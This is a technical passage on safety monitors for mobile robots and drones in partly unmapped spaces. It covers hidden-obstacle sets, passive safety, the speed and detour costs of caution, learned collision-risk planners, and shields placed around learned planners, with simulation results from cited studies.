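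In 20 simulated climbs through a 1.5 m opening, SCOPE's search method reached the goal every time and, apart from grazing contacts at cell edges, kept the drone's body in known-free space. SCOPE also reimplemented the search methods of three other planners. One stayed in observed space but did not direct its exploration toward the space it still needed to see, and it reached the goal once. Another let the drone fly only in directions its camera could cover, which ruled out steep climbs, and it never reached the goal. The third checked only that the drone had already seen the points along its path, not the full volume around them. It reached the goal 18 times, but the drone's body entered unchecked space in each of those runs.

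Cheap ground robots often have a few narrow distance sensors with blind spots between them. In *Collision Avoidance for Mobile Robots with Limited Sensing and Limited Information*, Phan, Yang and colleagues assume that every obstacle has a minimum edge length and no very sharp corners. Under this assumption, readings on both sides of a gap limit what could be hidden inside it, and the robot stops when the readings no longer rule out a collision before the next check. The assumption is reasonable for warehouse racks and pallets, but a chair leg would violate it.

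### Free space that someone may have entered

The hidden obstacles discussed so far were stationary. If they can move, space that was empty a moment ago may now be occupied. In October 2023, a Waymo driverless car in San Francisco collided with a car that had been hidden behind a bus. In February 2024, another Waymo car there struck a cyclist hidden behind a delivery truck, and in April 2024, a third Waymo car collided with a turning car hidden behind an SUV in Phoenix.

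A monitor cannot guarantee safety around hidden obstacles without an assumed limit on their speed. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) gives the example of a car that pulls out from behind a building. Pulling out would be dangerous if the hidden traffic were fast enough, however far away it was. If hidden cars are assumed to stay below a maximum speed, the driver can approach slowly enough to stay safe.

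Given a speed limit, the monitor can keep track of where hidden people or vehicles might be. Let $H_k$ be the set of places where one could be in cycle $k$, and let $R(H_k)$ be all the places they could reach by the next cycle. If $F_{k+1}$ is the space that the sensors then find empty, the new set is

$$H_{k+1} = R(H_k) \setminus F_{k+1}.$$

The hidden set grows every cycle, and each observation shrinks it. It also includes people the robot has seen who have since passed out of view. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) computes such sets on a grid and keeps them smaller by assuming vehicles follow their lane's driving direction.

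For example, a robot looks into a side corridor and finds the first 6 m empty, and then a parked trolley blocks its view. If people walk at up to 1.5 m/s, anyone hidden in the corridor is at least 3 m from the junction after 2 seconds but could reach it after 4 seconds. A monitor without memory would have to assume immediately that a person was standing right behind the trolley.

Memory of past observations is useful but not essential. The method in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) prevented every collision in three intersection scenarios without tracking hidden areas, which the paper left to future work. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) uses past observations to rule out possible hidden vehicles that the sensors would have detected earlier, and a longer history leaves fewer possibilities.

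Gatekeeper can use these sets because its perceived safe set already depends on time. A place that is free now stops counting as safe once someone hidden could have reached it.

### Hoping for an empty road

Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, use hidden sets inside a planner for driverless cars. The planner builds a tree of possible speed profiles, one segment at a time, and keeps a segment only if it meets two conditions:

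- The car avoids all visible traffic if that traffic moves as predicted and nobody emerges from hiding.
- At the end of the segment, the car can still brake to a stop without hitting anything that visible or hidden traffic could do within its limits.

When the planner extends the tree, it assumes that nobody came into view during the previous segment. It can then remove the newly visible space from the hidden set, which allows faster driving later. This assumption is safe because the car has a checked braking manoeuvre ready if someone appears.

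The test was a simulated single lane over the crest of a hill. The car started at 14 m/s and aimed for 15 m/s, while its view shrank from 50 m to 15 m. It could brake at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 s. To stop within 15 m for a stationary car just out of view, it could drive at no more than about 11.3 m/s, since

$$0.2v + \frac{v^2}{2 \cdot 5} \le 15.$$

Nyberg and colleagues compared three versions of the planner, each with an empty road and with a stationary car hidden behind the crest. The first version ignored hidden traffic, kept its speed and could not stop in time for the car. The second version, which added a safety filter for hidden traffic, drove normally for 2 seconds and then braked hard, whether or not a car was there. If the road was empty, it then accelerated rapidly until the filter intervened again. The full planner slowed down before the crest, never needed the filter and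 stopped in time for the car.

The filter alone was enough for safety in this test, and the planner made the drive smoother. But the only hidden obstacle was stationary and in the same lane, so the test did not cover crossing traffic like that in the Waymo collisions. The guarantee also assumes perfect detection of everything in view. It does not cover a hidden driver who breaks traffic rules, because the planner uses those rules to limit the hidden sets.

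### At rest before any collision

In that planner, the braking manoeuvre and the check both end when the car stops. A stopped robot is not necessarily safe among moving obstacles, because one of them can run into it. In *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments*, Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi point out that a robot with a limited view in an unknown, changing environment cannot in general guarantee that no collision will ever happen.

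*Passive safety* guarantees only that the robot is at rest if a collision happens. The failure set then contains only collisions in which the robot is moving. Standing still is therefore safe forever by definition, and braking to a stop works as a backup even if a moving obstacle could later hit the robot.

Passive safety still requires more room than a static world does, because the other party keeps moving while the robot brakes. Suppose the robot on the line approaches a blind corner at distance $s$, and a person may come toward it at speed $w$. The robot needs $v/a$ seconds to stop, so the condition becomes

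$$s \ge \frac{v^2}{2a} + \frac{wv}{a}.$$

A robot moving at 2 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 1 m to stop, but it needs 2.5 m of clearance if a hidden person could be walking toward it at 1.5 m/s. At 3 m from the corner, allowing for that person lowers the robot's highest safe speed from about 3.5 m/s to 2.3 m/s.

Passive safety doesn't restrict where the robot stops, so a delivery robot that halts in front of a forklift meets the standard even if the forklift has no room to brake. In *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer also study *passive friendly safety*, which adds the requirement that the robot leave others enough time and space to avoid it. If the forklift drives at 3 m/s and brakes at 1.5 m/s², it needs 3 m to stop. The robot, travelling at 2 m/s, must then start braking at least 7 m from the forklift, compared with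 4 m for passive safety, and farther away if the driver takes time to react.

Even this only makes it possible for the other party to stop. The model in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) requires that the obstacle be able to stop without a collision, but not that it actually stop, so a driver looking at a phone can still hit the robot.

### Keeping an escape route

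The stronger alternative is to require a manoeuvre that keeps the robot out of reach of anything hidden. *OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) does this with a backup barrier. It encloses each hidden region in a convex polygon, expands the polygon at the top speed of a hidden obstacle, and adds a margin for the size of the robot and the obstacle. The backup manoeuvre steers the robot away from the nearest hidden regions, and the filter permits only inputs that keep this manoeuvre possible.

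A stopped robot meets this standard only until the growing region reaches it. Without new observations, the robot has to retreat at least as fast as hidden obstacles can advance, or reach a place they cannot enter. A drone may manage this, but a delivery robot that people can outrun usually cannot. For such a robot, passive safety is often the most a monitor can guarantee.

In the simulated tests, the robot and the hidden obstacles could move at up to 1 m/s. The robot had to cross a 30 by 30 m area several times among moving obstacles that hid one another. In the most crowded settings, OcclusionCBF succeeded in 86% of 100 trials with a robot that had a limited turning rate, and in 70% with one that had limited acceleration. These were the best results among the methods that enforced all their constraints, and each decision took less than 5 ms. *OA-MPC* (2022) plans against similar reachable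 sets but requires each plan to end at a stop. It took 69 to 187 ms per decision, and the tests put it at a disadvantage because it assumes that the objects blocking the view stand still.

In the other trials, the robot collided or the filter found no permitted input, even though Kim and colleagues prove that neither can happen under their assumptions. The proof requires the robot to pass the safety test again after every new scan. A moving obstacle can create a new hidden region right beside the robot, and nothing guarantees an escape from it. In the tests, Kim and colleagues also replaced the proof's verified final set with a simple distance margin. When they relaxed the condition on the end of the escape, the robot with limited acceleration succeeded more often in crowded settings, so requiring a complete escape was causing some of the failures.

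They also recreated a blind crossing with two wheeled robots and a wall. A barrier filter that considered only visible obstacles let the first robot drive on until the second one appeared, too late to avoid a collision. With OcclusionCBF, the first robot steered away from the hidden area before the second came into view, and it reached its goal.

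## What caution costs: speed, detours and refusals

A safety monitor sometimes slows, diverts or stops a robot whose original plan would have worked. In the gatekeeper experiment, for example, the drone did not fly through a gap that was physically wide enough for it. Better algorithms can remove some of this conservatism, but the safety guarantee requires the rest.

### Four sources of conservatism

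Every monitor that relies on the worst-case map is more cautious because it treats unknown space as blocked. Using worst-case bounds on disturbances and obstacle motion also adds caution. So does a weak backup controller, because the monitor must leave room for a poor escape even if the robot is capable of a better one. Finally, a monitor may intervene earlier than its own safe set requires.

The robot on the line shows how large each effect can be. It approaches the frontier at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². If the corridor beyond the frontier is empty, the robot does not need to brake. The table shows where each monitor makes it start braking.

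| What the monitor does | Braking begins |
|---|---|
| Treats unknown space as blocked, but is otherwise ideal | 1 m from the frontier |
| Also allows for a slope that could reduce braking by 0.5 m/s² | 1.33 m |
| Relies on a backup that brakes at only 1 m/s² | 2 m |
| Uses a barrier condition with $\gamma = 1$ per second | 3 m |

These effects can compound. The slope alone adds 0.33 m and the weak backup alone adds 1 m. But if the slope reduces the weak backup's braking from 1 to 0.5 m/s², the robot needs 4 m to stop, which is 3 m more than the ideal monitor requires.

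An engineer can improve the backup or have the monitor intervene later without weakening the guarantee. Tightening a worst-case bound requires better knowledge of the robot or its surroundings, and a bound that is too tight makes the guarantee false. Treating unknown space as blocked is the hardest precaution to give up, because a robot has no alternative if it must be safe in every building consistent with its measurements.

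A safety monitor that allows for how far obstacles could move may leave a robot with no permitted motion. Agrawal and colleagues warn that this could happen to their quadrotor, whose monitor searches for free space in a block of the map that extends 2 m from the drone on each side. If people could walk into that block at 1.5 m/s, they could reach its centre in 1.3 s. The monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre for 2 s, so none of the block would count as safe by the end of the simulation.

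### The speed limit set by the sensors

A robot that treats unknown space as blocked must be able to stop within the space its sensors have cleared. In a long, straight corridor, the frontier stays one sensing range $R$ ahead of the robot. If the robot takes a time $t_d$ to react and then brakes at $a$, its speed $v$ must satisfy

$$v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le R, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v_{\max} = \sqrt{a^2 t_d^2 + 2aR} - a\,t_d.$$

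With a range of 8 m, braking of 2 m/s² and no delay, the speed limit is $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$ m/s. A delay of 0.5 s lowers it to about 4.7 m/s. No planner or monitor can raise this limit without giving up the guarantee.

Without a delay, the speed limit grows with the square root of the sensor range, so doubling the range to 16 m raises the limit by only 41%, to 8 m/s. Fast flight therefore requires both long-range sensors and strong brakes. The drone SUPER, which flew at over 20 m/s with a 70 m laser scanner, would need to brake at about 2.9 m/s² to stop from 20 m/s within that range. With a camera that sees only 8 m, it would need to brake at 25 m/s².

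The speed limit depends on the range the monitor uses, which may be shorter than the sensor's. The camera on Agrawal and colleagues' quadrotor had a range of 8 m, but their monitor considered only the block around the drone, which extends 2 m straight ahead. With braking of 2 m/s², this shorter range would lower the limit to 2.8 m/s. The drone flew at a target speed of 1 m/s, so the smaller block probably slowed it little. Walls also shorten the range. If a blind corner puts the frontier 1 m ahead, the same robot may approach at no more than 2 m/s, even if its sensor could see farther in the open.

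### Longer routes and slower flights

Caution makes flights longer as well as slower if the planner itself avoids unknown space. Tordesillas and colleagues report that, in ten simulated forests of 50 by 50 m, flights averaged 105.3 m when the RRT\* planner treated unknown space as free and 155.8 m, or 48% more, when it treated that space as occupied. Each version reached the goal in nine of the ten forests.

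FASTER plans through unknown space but keeps a safe trajectory in known-free space. It reached the goal in all ten tests and flew 77.6 m on average. It differs from the RRT\* planners in other ways, so its treatment of unknown space explains only part of the improvement. Still, the result shows that a drone can keep a safe way out without taking the detours of a cautious planner.

Tordesillas and colleagues also compared FASTER with their own earlier planner, which kept its local trajectories in known-free space. In the forests, the average flight time fell from 61.2 to 29.2 s, while the average distance fell by only 8%. When the drone had to escape a simulated dead end, the time fell from 37.6 to 13.8 s over almost the same distance. Most of the time saved came from flying faster, not from shorter routes. FASTER also gives its optimiser more freedom in fitting trajectories through free space,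 which probably accounts for some of the gain.

### Following the edge of a wildfire

Agrawal and colleagues compared how much different safety methods reduced performance in a simulated wildfire. A helicopter had to follow the edge of a spreading fire for 50 minutes, staying 100 m away and flying at 15 m/s. The fire's perimeter was initially 16 km long. Every ten seconds, the helicopter received an image of the fire within 1 km of its position. Its software's only information about how fast the fire could spread was an upper limit of 8 km/h.

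They tested the nominal planner alone and with three safety methods: FASTER, gatekeeper, and a backup filter that mixes the planner's command with the backup command. Singletary and colleagues later tested a similar filter on an F-16. For both gatekeeper and the mixing filter, the backup was to fly straight away from the fire.

| Method | Closest to the fire | Mean distance | Mean speed | Result |
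|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal planner alone | −32 m | 98 m | 15.1 m/s | Entered the fire three times |
| FASTER | 40 m | 101 m | 12.6 m/s | Became trapped in a pocket |
| Mixing filter | 81 m | 240 m | 10.1 m/s | Safe, but far away and slow |
| gatekeeper | 49 m | 108 m | 14.9 m/s | Safe and close to both targets |

The nominal planner, which used a simplified model of the helicopter and had no safety check, flew it up to 32 m into the fire. FASTER kept the helicopter out of the fire, but the fire surrounded it. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to FASTER's finite planning horizon. Its trajectories were safe within that horizon, but in a changing environment it could not ensure that they could be continued safely beyond it.

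The mixing filter was safe but kept the helicopter more than twice as far from the fire as intended. The planner steered along the fire's edge while the backup steered directly away from it, so even a small share of the backup command pushed the helicopter off its route. The filter was this conservative because it changes the command before the helicopter reaches the edge of the safe set.

Gatekeeper followed the nominal plan exactly until it had to switch, and the helicopter flew an average of only 8 m farther from the fire than intended. Gatekeeper also rightly refused to follow the nominal plan into the pocket that trapped FASTER, because it could not find a candidate trajectory with a safe way out.

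Neither FASTER nor the mixing filter was designed for a spreading hazard with limited sensing, so Agrawal and colleagues had to adapt both for the comparison, and better adaptations may be possible. The results also come from a single simulated fire.

In the same simulation, Agrawal and colleagues doubled the worst-case bound on the fire's spread rate to 16 km/h. With this bound, gatekeeper kept the helicopter safe, but the helicopter's mean distance from the fire rose by 37% to 148 m and its mean speed fell by 19% to 12.1 m/s. They call this a modest effect for a doubled bound.

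The effect is probably modest because the helicopter, with a target speed of 15 m/s (54 km/h), can still easily outrun a fire that spreads at 16 km/h. The same change could have a much larger effect on a slower vehicle, and if the assumed fire were faster than the vehicle, flying away would no longer work as a backup.

### How often a filter leaves the planner alone

Distance and speed depend on the task. In their April 2026 comparison of backup-based filters, Kim and colleagues use a more general measure, the *filter-inactive set*. It contains all states in which the filter passes on the nominal command unchanged:

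$$\mathcal{I} = \{\,x : \pi_{\text{filter}}(x) = \pi_{\text{nom}}(x)\,\}.$$

If two filters offer the same protection, the one with the larger inactive set intervenes in fewer situations. Kim and colleagues compared gatekeeper, model predictive shielding and backup barriers, using the same nominal and backup controllers for all three.

They prove that gatekeeper's inactive set contains the whole inactive set of shielding, because gatekeeper's search includes the one switching time that shielding tests.

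The result for backup barriers is slightly weaker. It covers every state where the barrier filter is inactive, provided the filter would also be inactive at all nearby states in its safe set. From such a state, the robot can briefly follow the nominal plan without triggering the filter. The filter never lets the robot leave the set of states from which the backup works, so the backup still works at the end of that stretch. Following the nominal plan for that stretch and then switching to the backup is therefore a valid candidate for gatekeeper.

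The argument fails at the edge of the barrier filter's inactive set, where the filter may accept the current command but intervene an instant later. That may leave gatekeeper with no stretch of nominal motion to certify.

Neither result accounts for how much a filter changes the planner's command when it intervenes. A backup barrier may change the command only slightly, whereas gatekeeper switches completely to the backup. A robot could therefore lose less progress under a filter that intervenes more often.

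Kim and colleagues tested the filters in the hallway with a side pocket described above and on a simulated highway. On the highway, the car's own lane was clear and another vehicle was moving in the next lane. The backup was to change to an empty lane beyond that lane. The table shows how often each filter kept the nominal command.

| Filter | Hallway | Reached the goal in the hallway | Highway |
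|---|---|---|---|
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 67.5% |
| Backup barrier | 28.8% | no | 60.8% |

In the highway test, the car could safely have stayed in its lane, but shielding and the backup barrier made it change lanes because they kept checking whether an almost immediate lane change would work. Kim and colleagues call this problem "safety evaluation on backup", because the filter checks the backup manoeuvre instead of the robot's planned one. A poor backup makes all three filters more conservative and can hide gatekeeper's advantage over the other two.

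The percentages are averages over only five trials with different starting conditions, and Dimitra Panagou, one of gatekeeper's developers, co-wrote the paper. Both scenarios also suit gatekeeper, because the robot gains a lot from delaying its backup.

Gatekeeper's advantage may be smaller in unmapped space. In the hallway, it searched 10 s ahead and then simulated up to 12 s of backup, so it needed to predict the obstacle's motion up to 22 s ahead. An exploring robot rarely has such a forecast. The robot also cannot use any switching time that would take it across the frontier. If the robot can always brake and nothing around it moves, searching for later switching times does not let gatekeeper accept any more plans, as with the robot on the line.

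### The best that a safe robot could do

Janson and colleagues propose judging a cautious planner against the best performance that any safe policy could achieve in the same environment with the same sensors. This standard is achievable in principle. The time a robot would need with a complete map is a poor standard, because a robot without the map cannot safely match it.

Let $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_N$ be a sequence of actions that takes the robot to the goal, and let $c(\sigma_k)$ be the cost of an action, such as its duration. Let $F_{k-1}$ be all the space the sensors have found to be free before action $k$. The benchmark is

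$$\tilde{c}^* = \min_{\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} c(\sigma_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sigma_k \cap \mathrm{ICS}(F_{k-1}) = \emptyset \ \text{ for every } k,$$

where $\mathrm{ICS}(F)$ is the set of states from which the robot cannot avoid leaving $F$. The minimisation uses the true map, so it finds the best route. But every action on that route must be as cautious as if the robot did not have the map.

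Suppose a robot has to cover 100 m of empty corridor from a standing start, without stopping at the end. It can accelerate and brake at 2 m/s², has a top speed of 10 m/s and can sense 8 m ahead. With a complete map, it would take 12.5 s. Without one, it must stay below 5.7 m/s so that it can always stop within the 8 m it can sense, and the best possible time is 19.1 s. If a real planner takes 22 s, it is 76% slower than a robot with the map but 15% slower than the best possible time without one. The safety guarantee accounts for 6.6 s of the 9.5 s delay, and better planning could save at most the other 2.9 s.

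Janson and colleagues prove that no safe policy can beat this benchmark, because every safe policy has to obey the constraint. To prove that some safe policy achieves the benchmark, they construct one that starts with a guess of the whole map and follows the best cautious route for that guess. If the sensors detect an obstacle that contradicts the guess, the policy updates the guess and plans again.

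If the guess happens to be right, the policy matches the benchmark exactly. If it is wrong, the policy is slower but still safe.

The benchmark is mainly useful as a concept, since calculating it requires a great deal of computation. Janson and colleagues did not measure how close their practical planner comes to it.

### The case for learning the risk

Some researchers disagree that a planner must treat unknown space as blocked. A person walking down an office corridor does not prepare to stop before every corner, because corridors usually continue. In *High-Speed Autonomous Navigation of Unknown Environments using Learned Probabilities of Collision*, Richter, Ware and Roy (2014) gave a small driverless car similar experience by simulating 250 drives on one map. They used these drives to train a statistical model to predict the risk of a collision from the car's speed, its distance from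 obstacles and the frontier, and its speed toward each. The planner then balanced this risk against the time each manoeuvre would save.

They compared this planner with a greedy planner that treated unknown space as free and a conservative planner that could always stop before reaching it. The table gives the average time to the goal and the share of 50 simulated runs that succeeded.

| Map | Greedy | Conservative | Learned |
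|---|---|---|---|
| Training map | 7.1 s, 20% | 14.9 s, 100% | 9.1 s, 100% |
| Test map 1 | 6.5 s, 32% | 18.6 s, 96% | 13.7 s, 94% |
| Test map 2 | 3.3 s, 46% | 8.4 s, 100% | 6.8 s, 100% |
| Test map 3 | 6.1 s, 12% | 10.0 s, 92% | 7.9 s, 100% |

The learned planner was 19% to 39% quicker than the conservative one, with a similar success rate. It drove farther on every map because it swung wide around blind corners. This gave the laser scanner an earlier view of what lay behind them, so the car could keep its speed.

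Richter, Vega-Brown and Roy (2015), in *Bayesian Learning for Safe High-Speed Navigation in Unknown Environments*, developed the idea further. For each possible manoeuvre, their planner adds three terms and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total:

$$J_a + h + J_c\, f_c.$$

Here $J_a$ is the duration of the manoeuvre and $h$ is the estimated time from its end to the goal, assuming unknown space is free. The term $f_c$ is the predicted probability that the manoeuvre ends in an inevitable collision state, and $J_c$ is the penalty for a collision.

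To train the predictor, the researchers placed a simulated car at random points on a known map and generated its scanner's view from each point. They picked a manoeuvre that looked possible from that view and used the full map to check whether the car could still avoid a collision afterwards. The predictor therefore learns how often a risky-looking manoeuvre leaves the car able to avoid a collision, without modelling what buildings look like.

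In simulated hallways similar to the training data, the car drove about 80% faster with the learned planner than with a conservative one and always reached the goal, provided the collision penalty was high enough. On average, it exceeded the conservative planner's stopping-distance limit by 5.75 m. On a real car in a cluttered laboratory, the learned planner reached the goal in 11.5 s and the conservative one in 23.7 s. The conservative planner repeatedly slowed to about 1 m/s at corners, while the learned one drove through them at up to about 3 m/s.

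### What happens in an unfamiliar place

The main objection is that experience from one kind of place may be misleading in another. Richter and colleagues tested this by driving a car trained only in hallways through maps that combined hallways and forest. When the planner relied on training data alone, it accelerated to full speed in the forest, and only 3 of 25 runs succeeded.

Their remedy is to add a cautious default to the prediction:

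$$f_c = \frac{\alpha + \sum_i k_i y_i}{\alpha + \beta + \sum_i k_i}.$$

For each training example $i$, $y_i$ is 1 if a collision was inevitable and 0 otherwise, and $k_i$ measures how similar the example is to the present situation. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ act as counts of imaginary examples with and without a collision, respectively, and added up to 5 in the experiments. $\alpha$ is zero if the car can stop within known-free space and positive otherwise.

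Suppose a manoeuvre would leave the car unable to stop before the frontier, and all five imaginary examples count as collisions. In a familiar hallway, the planner may find the equivalent of 100 similar examples, two of which ended in a collision. The predicted risk is $7/105$, or about 7%, and the planner may accept it. In a forest for which the planner has no similar examples, the risk is $5/5$, or 100%, so a planner with a sufficiently high collision penalty behaves like the conservative one.

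With this default, all 25 runs through the mixed maps succeeded. This is a large improvement over 12%, but 25 straight successes would still be plausible with a true failure rate as high as about 11%.

Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, applied the same principle to a robot that navigates with a camera and a neural network. A second network, an *autoencoder*, learns to reproduce familiar images. When it reproduces an image badly, the image is probably new, and the robot returns to its safe default behaviour. In familiar environments, the robot drove 50% faster than with that behaviour alone.

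*Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017) also predicts collision probabilities in unfamiliar places, but it treats slow collisions as relatively harmless and aims to avoid fast ones, both during training and afterwards. This makes sense for a sturdy robot among walls and furniture, but less so for a drone that could fall after a light touch.

The cautious default works only if the software detects that a place is unfamiliar. Richter and colleagues' 2015 planner describes each situation with four numbers: the distance to the nearest known obstacle, the average open distance ahead, the length of the straight free path and the car's speed. It treats any two situations with the same four numbers as equally risky.

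A hospital corridor with a trolley parked behind each corner could violate this assumption. Until the car rounds the corner, the four numbers could be the same as in an empty office corridor. The planner would find plenty of similar examples and predict low risk, so the cautious default would have almost no effect. More detailed features or camera images might help, but they cannot reveal a trolley that is completely hidden.

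### A faster cautious planner

Part of the learned planners' advantage may come from weak baselines. The conservative planners in Richter and colleagues' experiments could always stop, but they did not choose their routes to get a better view. Janson and colleagues' planner does so by predicting what the sensors would detect along each route and how fast the robot could then safely drive. As a result, it also takes wide turns at blind corners, without any training.

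Janson and colleagues compared their safe planner with Richter and colleagues' 2015 learned planner in random hallways 1.2 m wide. They trained the learned planner on 50,000 hallway maps and varied its collision penalty to trade speed against risk. It matched the safe planner's average time only at a collision probability of about 5%. When they made it more cautious, its average time rose steeply to well above the safe planner's.

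This does not contradict the 80% speed gain, because the two experiments used different conservative planners, vehicles and hallways. But it suggests that a planner can achieve a large part of that gain and keep the guarantee. The comparison is weaker because Janson and colleagues ran their competitors' method themselves and assumed perfect sensors and an exactly known position. Their planner also needed 0.5 to 1.3 s of computation per action on a laptop, which is a long delay at high speed.

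A 5% chance of collision may be acceptable for a toy car that its owner can pick up and restart. A delivery robot with that risk per trip, making 20 trips a day, would have a 64% chance each day of at least one collision. Learned predictions could lower the risk in buildings like those in the training data, but neither paper offers a way to bound it in a new building.

Learned predictions can also help a cautious planner choose its route. The planner in Janson and colleagues' experiments simply assumed that all unseen space was free, except that visible walls continued for up to 12.5 cm. They suggest replacing this assumption with a learned prediction, which could direct the robot toward corridors that probably lead to the goal. The robot would still have to slow down at a blind corner, but it would waste less time on dead ends.

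## Putting the monitor around a learned planner

A trained planner can drive well in the buildings it learned from and crash in the next one. The case for putting a separate monitor around it, instead of trying to make the planner itself safe, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The planner is too complex to verify.
2. The monitor is simple enough to verify.
3. The monitor has the last word on every command.
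4. Therefore, the robot's safety does not depend on the planner.

In their review of backup-based filters, Kim and colleagues note that planners based on random sampling or on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) often lack formal safety guarantees. Good test results are a poor substitute for those guarantees. In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns images and instructions into robot commands, to park a simulated car. The model succeeded in every run that repeated a training episode, but in only 15.6% of 96 new scenarios. In 77.1% of the new runs, the car hit something or left the permitted area.

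The second premise holds for only part of the monitor. Gatekeeper's search has five steps and a short proof, but it relies on a map, a motion model and a position estimate. The software that produces these is long and mostly unverified. Engineers can verify only that, if the map and the error bounds are correct, the robot stays safe.

The third premise fails if any software changes the plan after the check. Kim, Majd and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding*, point out that some planners average many candidate trajectories, and that an average of safe trajectories may be unsafe. If one candidate passes a pillar on the left and another passes it on the right, their average may go through it. The monitor therefore has to check the final trajectory. Building safety into the planner's objective doesn't replace this check. *DualShield* (2026), a system for driverless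 cars, guides its planner with a reachability value function, but only as a penalty that the planner can trade against performance. The system therefore uses the same function again to filter the planner's output.

If the monitor's guarantee covers every plan the planner could propose, safety does not depend on how the planner chooses. A probabilistic guarantee may not cover them all. The monitor in JEPA-Shield surrounds each predicted trajectory with a margin that should contain the true motion with 95% probability, provided the plan resembles those in the calibration data. For a truck with a trailer, the planner compares 640 candidates in each of six rounds. Even if the 95% applied to every candidate, the true motion would leave the margin for about 32 of each 640. The planner might favour those candidates because their predicted motion looks better than the real motion would be, so safety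 with a monitor like this does depend on how the planner chooses.

### The doorway and the chair

Bajcsy and colleagues put their reachability monitor around a learned planner in 2019. A neural network took a camera image and the goal position and proposed a nearby state to drive to, and conventional software planned a smooth trajectory to that state.

In a simulation based on scans of a real building, the robot had to drive through a narrow hallway and then a doorway. Without the monitor, the robot got through the hallway but hit the door. The door blocked most of the camera's view, yet the planner moved the robot forward. With the monitor, the safety controller turned the robot on the spot until the camera had covered more of the space, and the robot then drove through to the goal.

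The hardware test used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in a cluttered room. The planner had trouble with sharp turns and, on its own, drove the robot into a chair near a corner. With the monitor, the safety controller steered the robot away from the chair, and then the planner took over again and reached the goal.

Bajcsy and colleagues show one path with the monitor and one without it in each setting, and they give no collision rates, so the tests show that the combination can work but not how reliably. In the hardware test, the planner used the live image, while the monitor used a map that was built beforehand and revealed during the test. On a robot that maps as it drives, glare or motion blur could mislead both.

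### Larger tests with parking vehicles

*Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding* reports 100 simulated trials for each of three vehicles, which had to park among 36 obstacles. Like a diffusion model, the planner refines random noise into a trajectory over 100 steps, but it scores candidates with a known motion model and needs no training. At each step, a shield simulates 20,000 candidates. It keeps each candidate's moves for as long as the vehicle could still stop safely after the next one, and replaces the rest with braking. The shield also checks the final trajectory.

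Kim and colleagues compared this with a penalty for unsafe trajectories and with *guidance*, which nudges trajectories away from obstacles. The table gives the share of trials that succeeded, then the share with a collision or a jackknifed trailer.

| Vehicle | Shield | Penalty | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 89%, 4% |
| Truck with trailer | 100%, 0% | 64%, 36% | 51%, 43% |
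| Truck with trailer and limited acceleration | 98%, 0% | 81%, 19% | 80%, 20% |

The penalty was enough for the car, but not for the trucks, which are much harder to reverse. Planning with the shield took 0.3 to 1.6 s on a powerful graphics processor. The experiment shows how well a shield works with a diffusion planner, but it provides little evidence about exploration because the planner is not learned and the obstacles were known in advance.

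JEPA-Shield uses a similar shield with learned predictions. Its planner relies on a *world model*, a network that compresses camera images into lists of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change after each action. A second network converts these predictions into the vehicle's expected motion, and a third marks the obstacles in the current image. The shield then checks whether the vehicle would stay clear of the marked obstacles, allowing for an error margin, and could still stop.

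Kim and colleagues ran 96 parking scenarios in each of three simulated settings.

| Setting | Success with the full shield | Shield without error margins | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 84.4% | 78.1% | 75.0% |
| Truck with trailer | 82.3% | 72.9% | 60.4% |
| Car in a photorealistic scene | 99.0% | 97.9% | 84.4% |

None of the 288 runs with the full shield was unsafe, which is consistent with a true unsafe rate of up to about 1%. Without the shield, 34.4% of the truck runs were unsafe. When only the error margins were removed, some runs in the first two settings were unsafe, so the shield needed to allow for prediction errors.

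An overhead camera captured the whole scene, so this test did not involve unmapped space either. Kim and colleagues also ran the vision-language-action model without the shield but never with it. It would have been useful to see whether the shield could make such an unreliable planner safe, and how often the car would still have parked.

### When the planner and the monitor make the same mistake

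Suppose a planner proposes a collision course on one trip in 100, and a monitor, tested separately, misses one collision course in 100. If the errors are unrelated, one trip in 10,000 ends in a crash. If the same misleading images always cause both errors, the rate is one in 100, the same as with no monitor.

The safety theorems assume that the monitor's map is always correct, so they do not distinguish these cases. The difference matters in practice because most robots have one main camera or scanner and one position estimate. When the map wrongly shows an obstacle such as a glass door as free space, a planner also tends to steer toward it, and the monitor approves the plan because of the same error.

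*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how much a second kind of sensor can help. In the experiment, a robot arm held an opaque bottle over a plate and had to avoid spilling rice. A camera could detect a spill but could not show beforehand whether the bottle was full. Both the planner and the monitor's world model used camera images.

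The researchers trained the planner to spill the rice and recorded the monitor's predictions without letting it intervene. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the command sequences that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor in the gripper made this mistake only once. Because the planner was trained to cause spills, the test shows how often the monitor missed them, but it doesn't show how often both modules would fail in normal use.

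### Safe plans that lead nowhere

A monitor checks whether a plan is safe, not whether it is useful. If a learned planner always gives the same command for the same image, one rejected plan can stop the robot for good. The robot brakes, the image stays the same, and the planner proposes the same motion again. In the doorway simulation, turning on the spot helped because it gave the planner a new image. In the gatekeeper experiment, virtual obstacles forced the planner to find another route.

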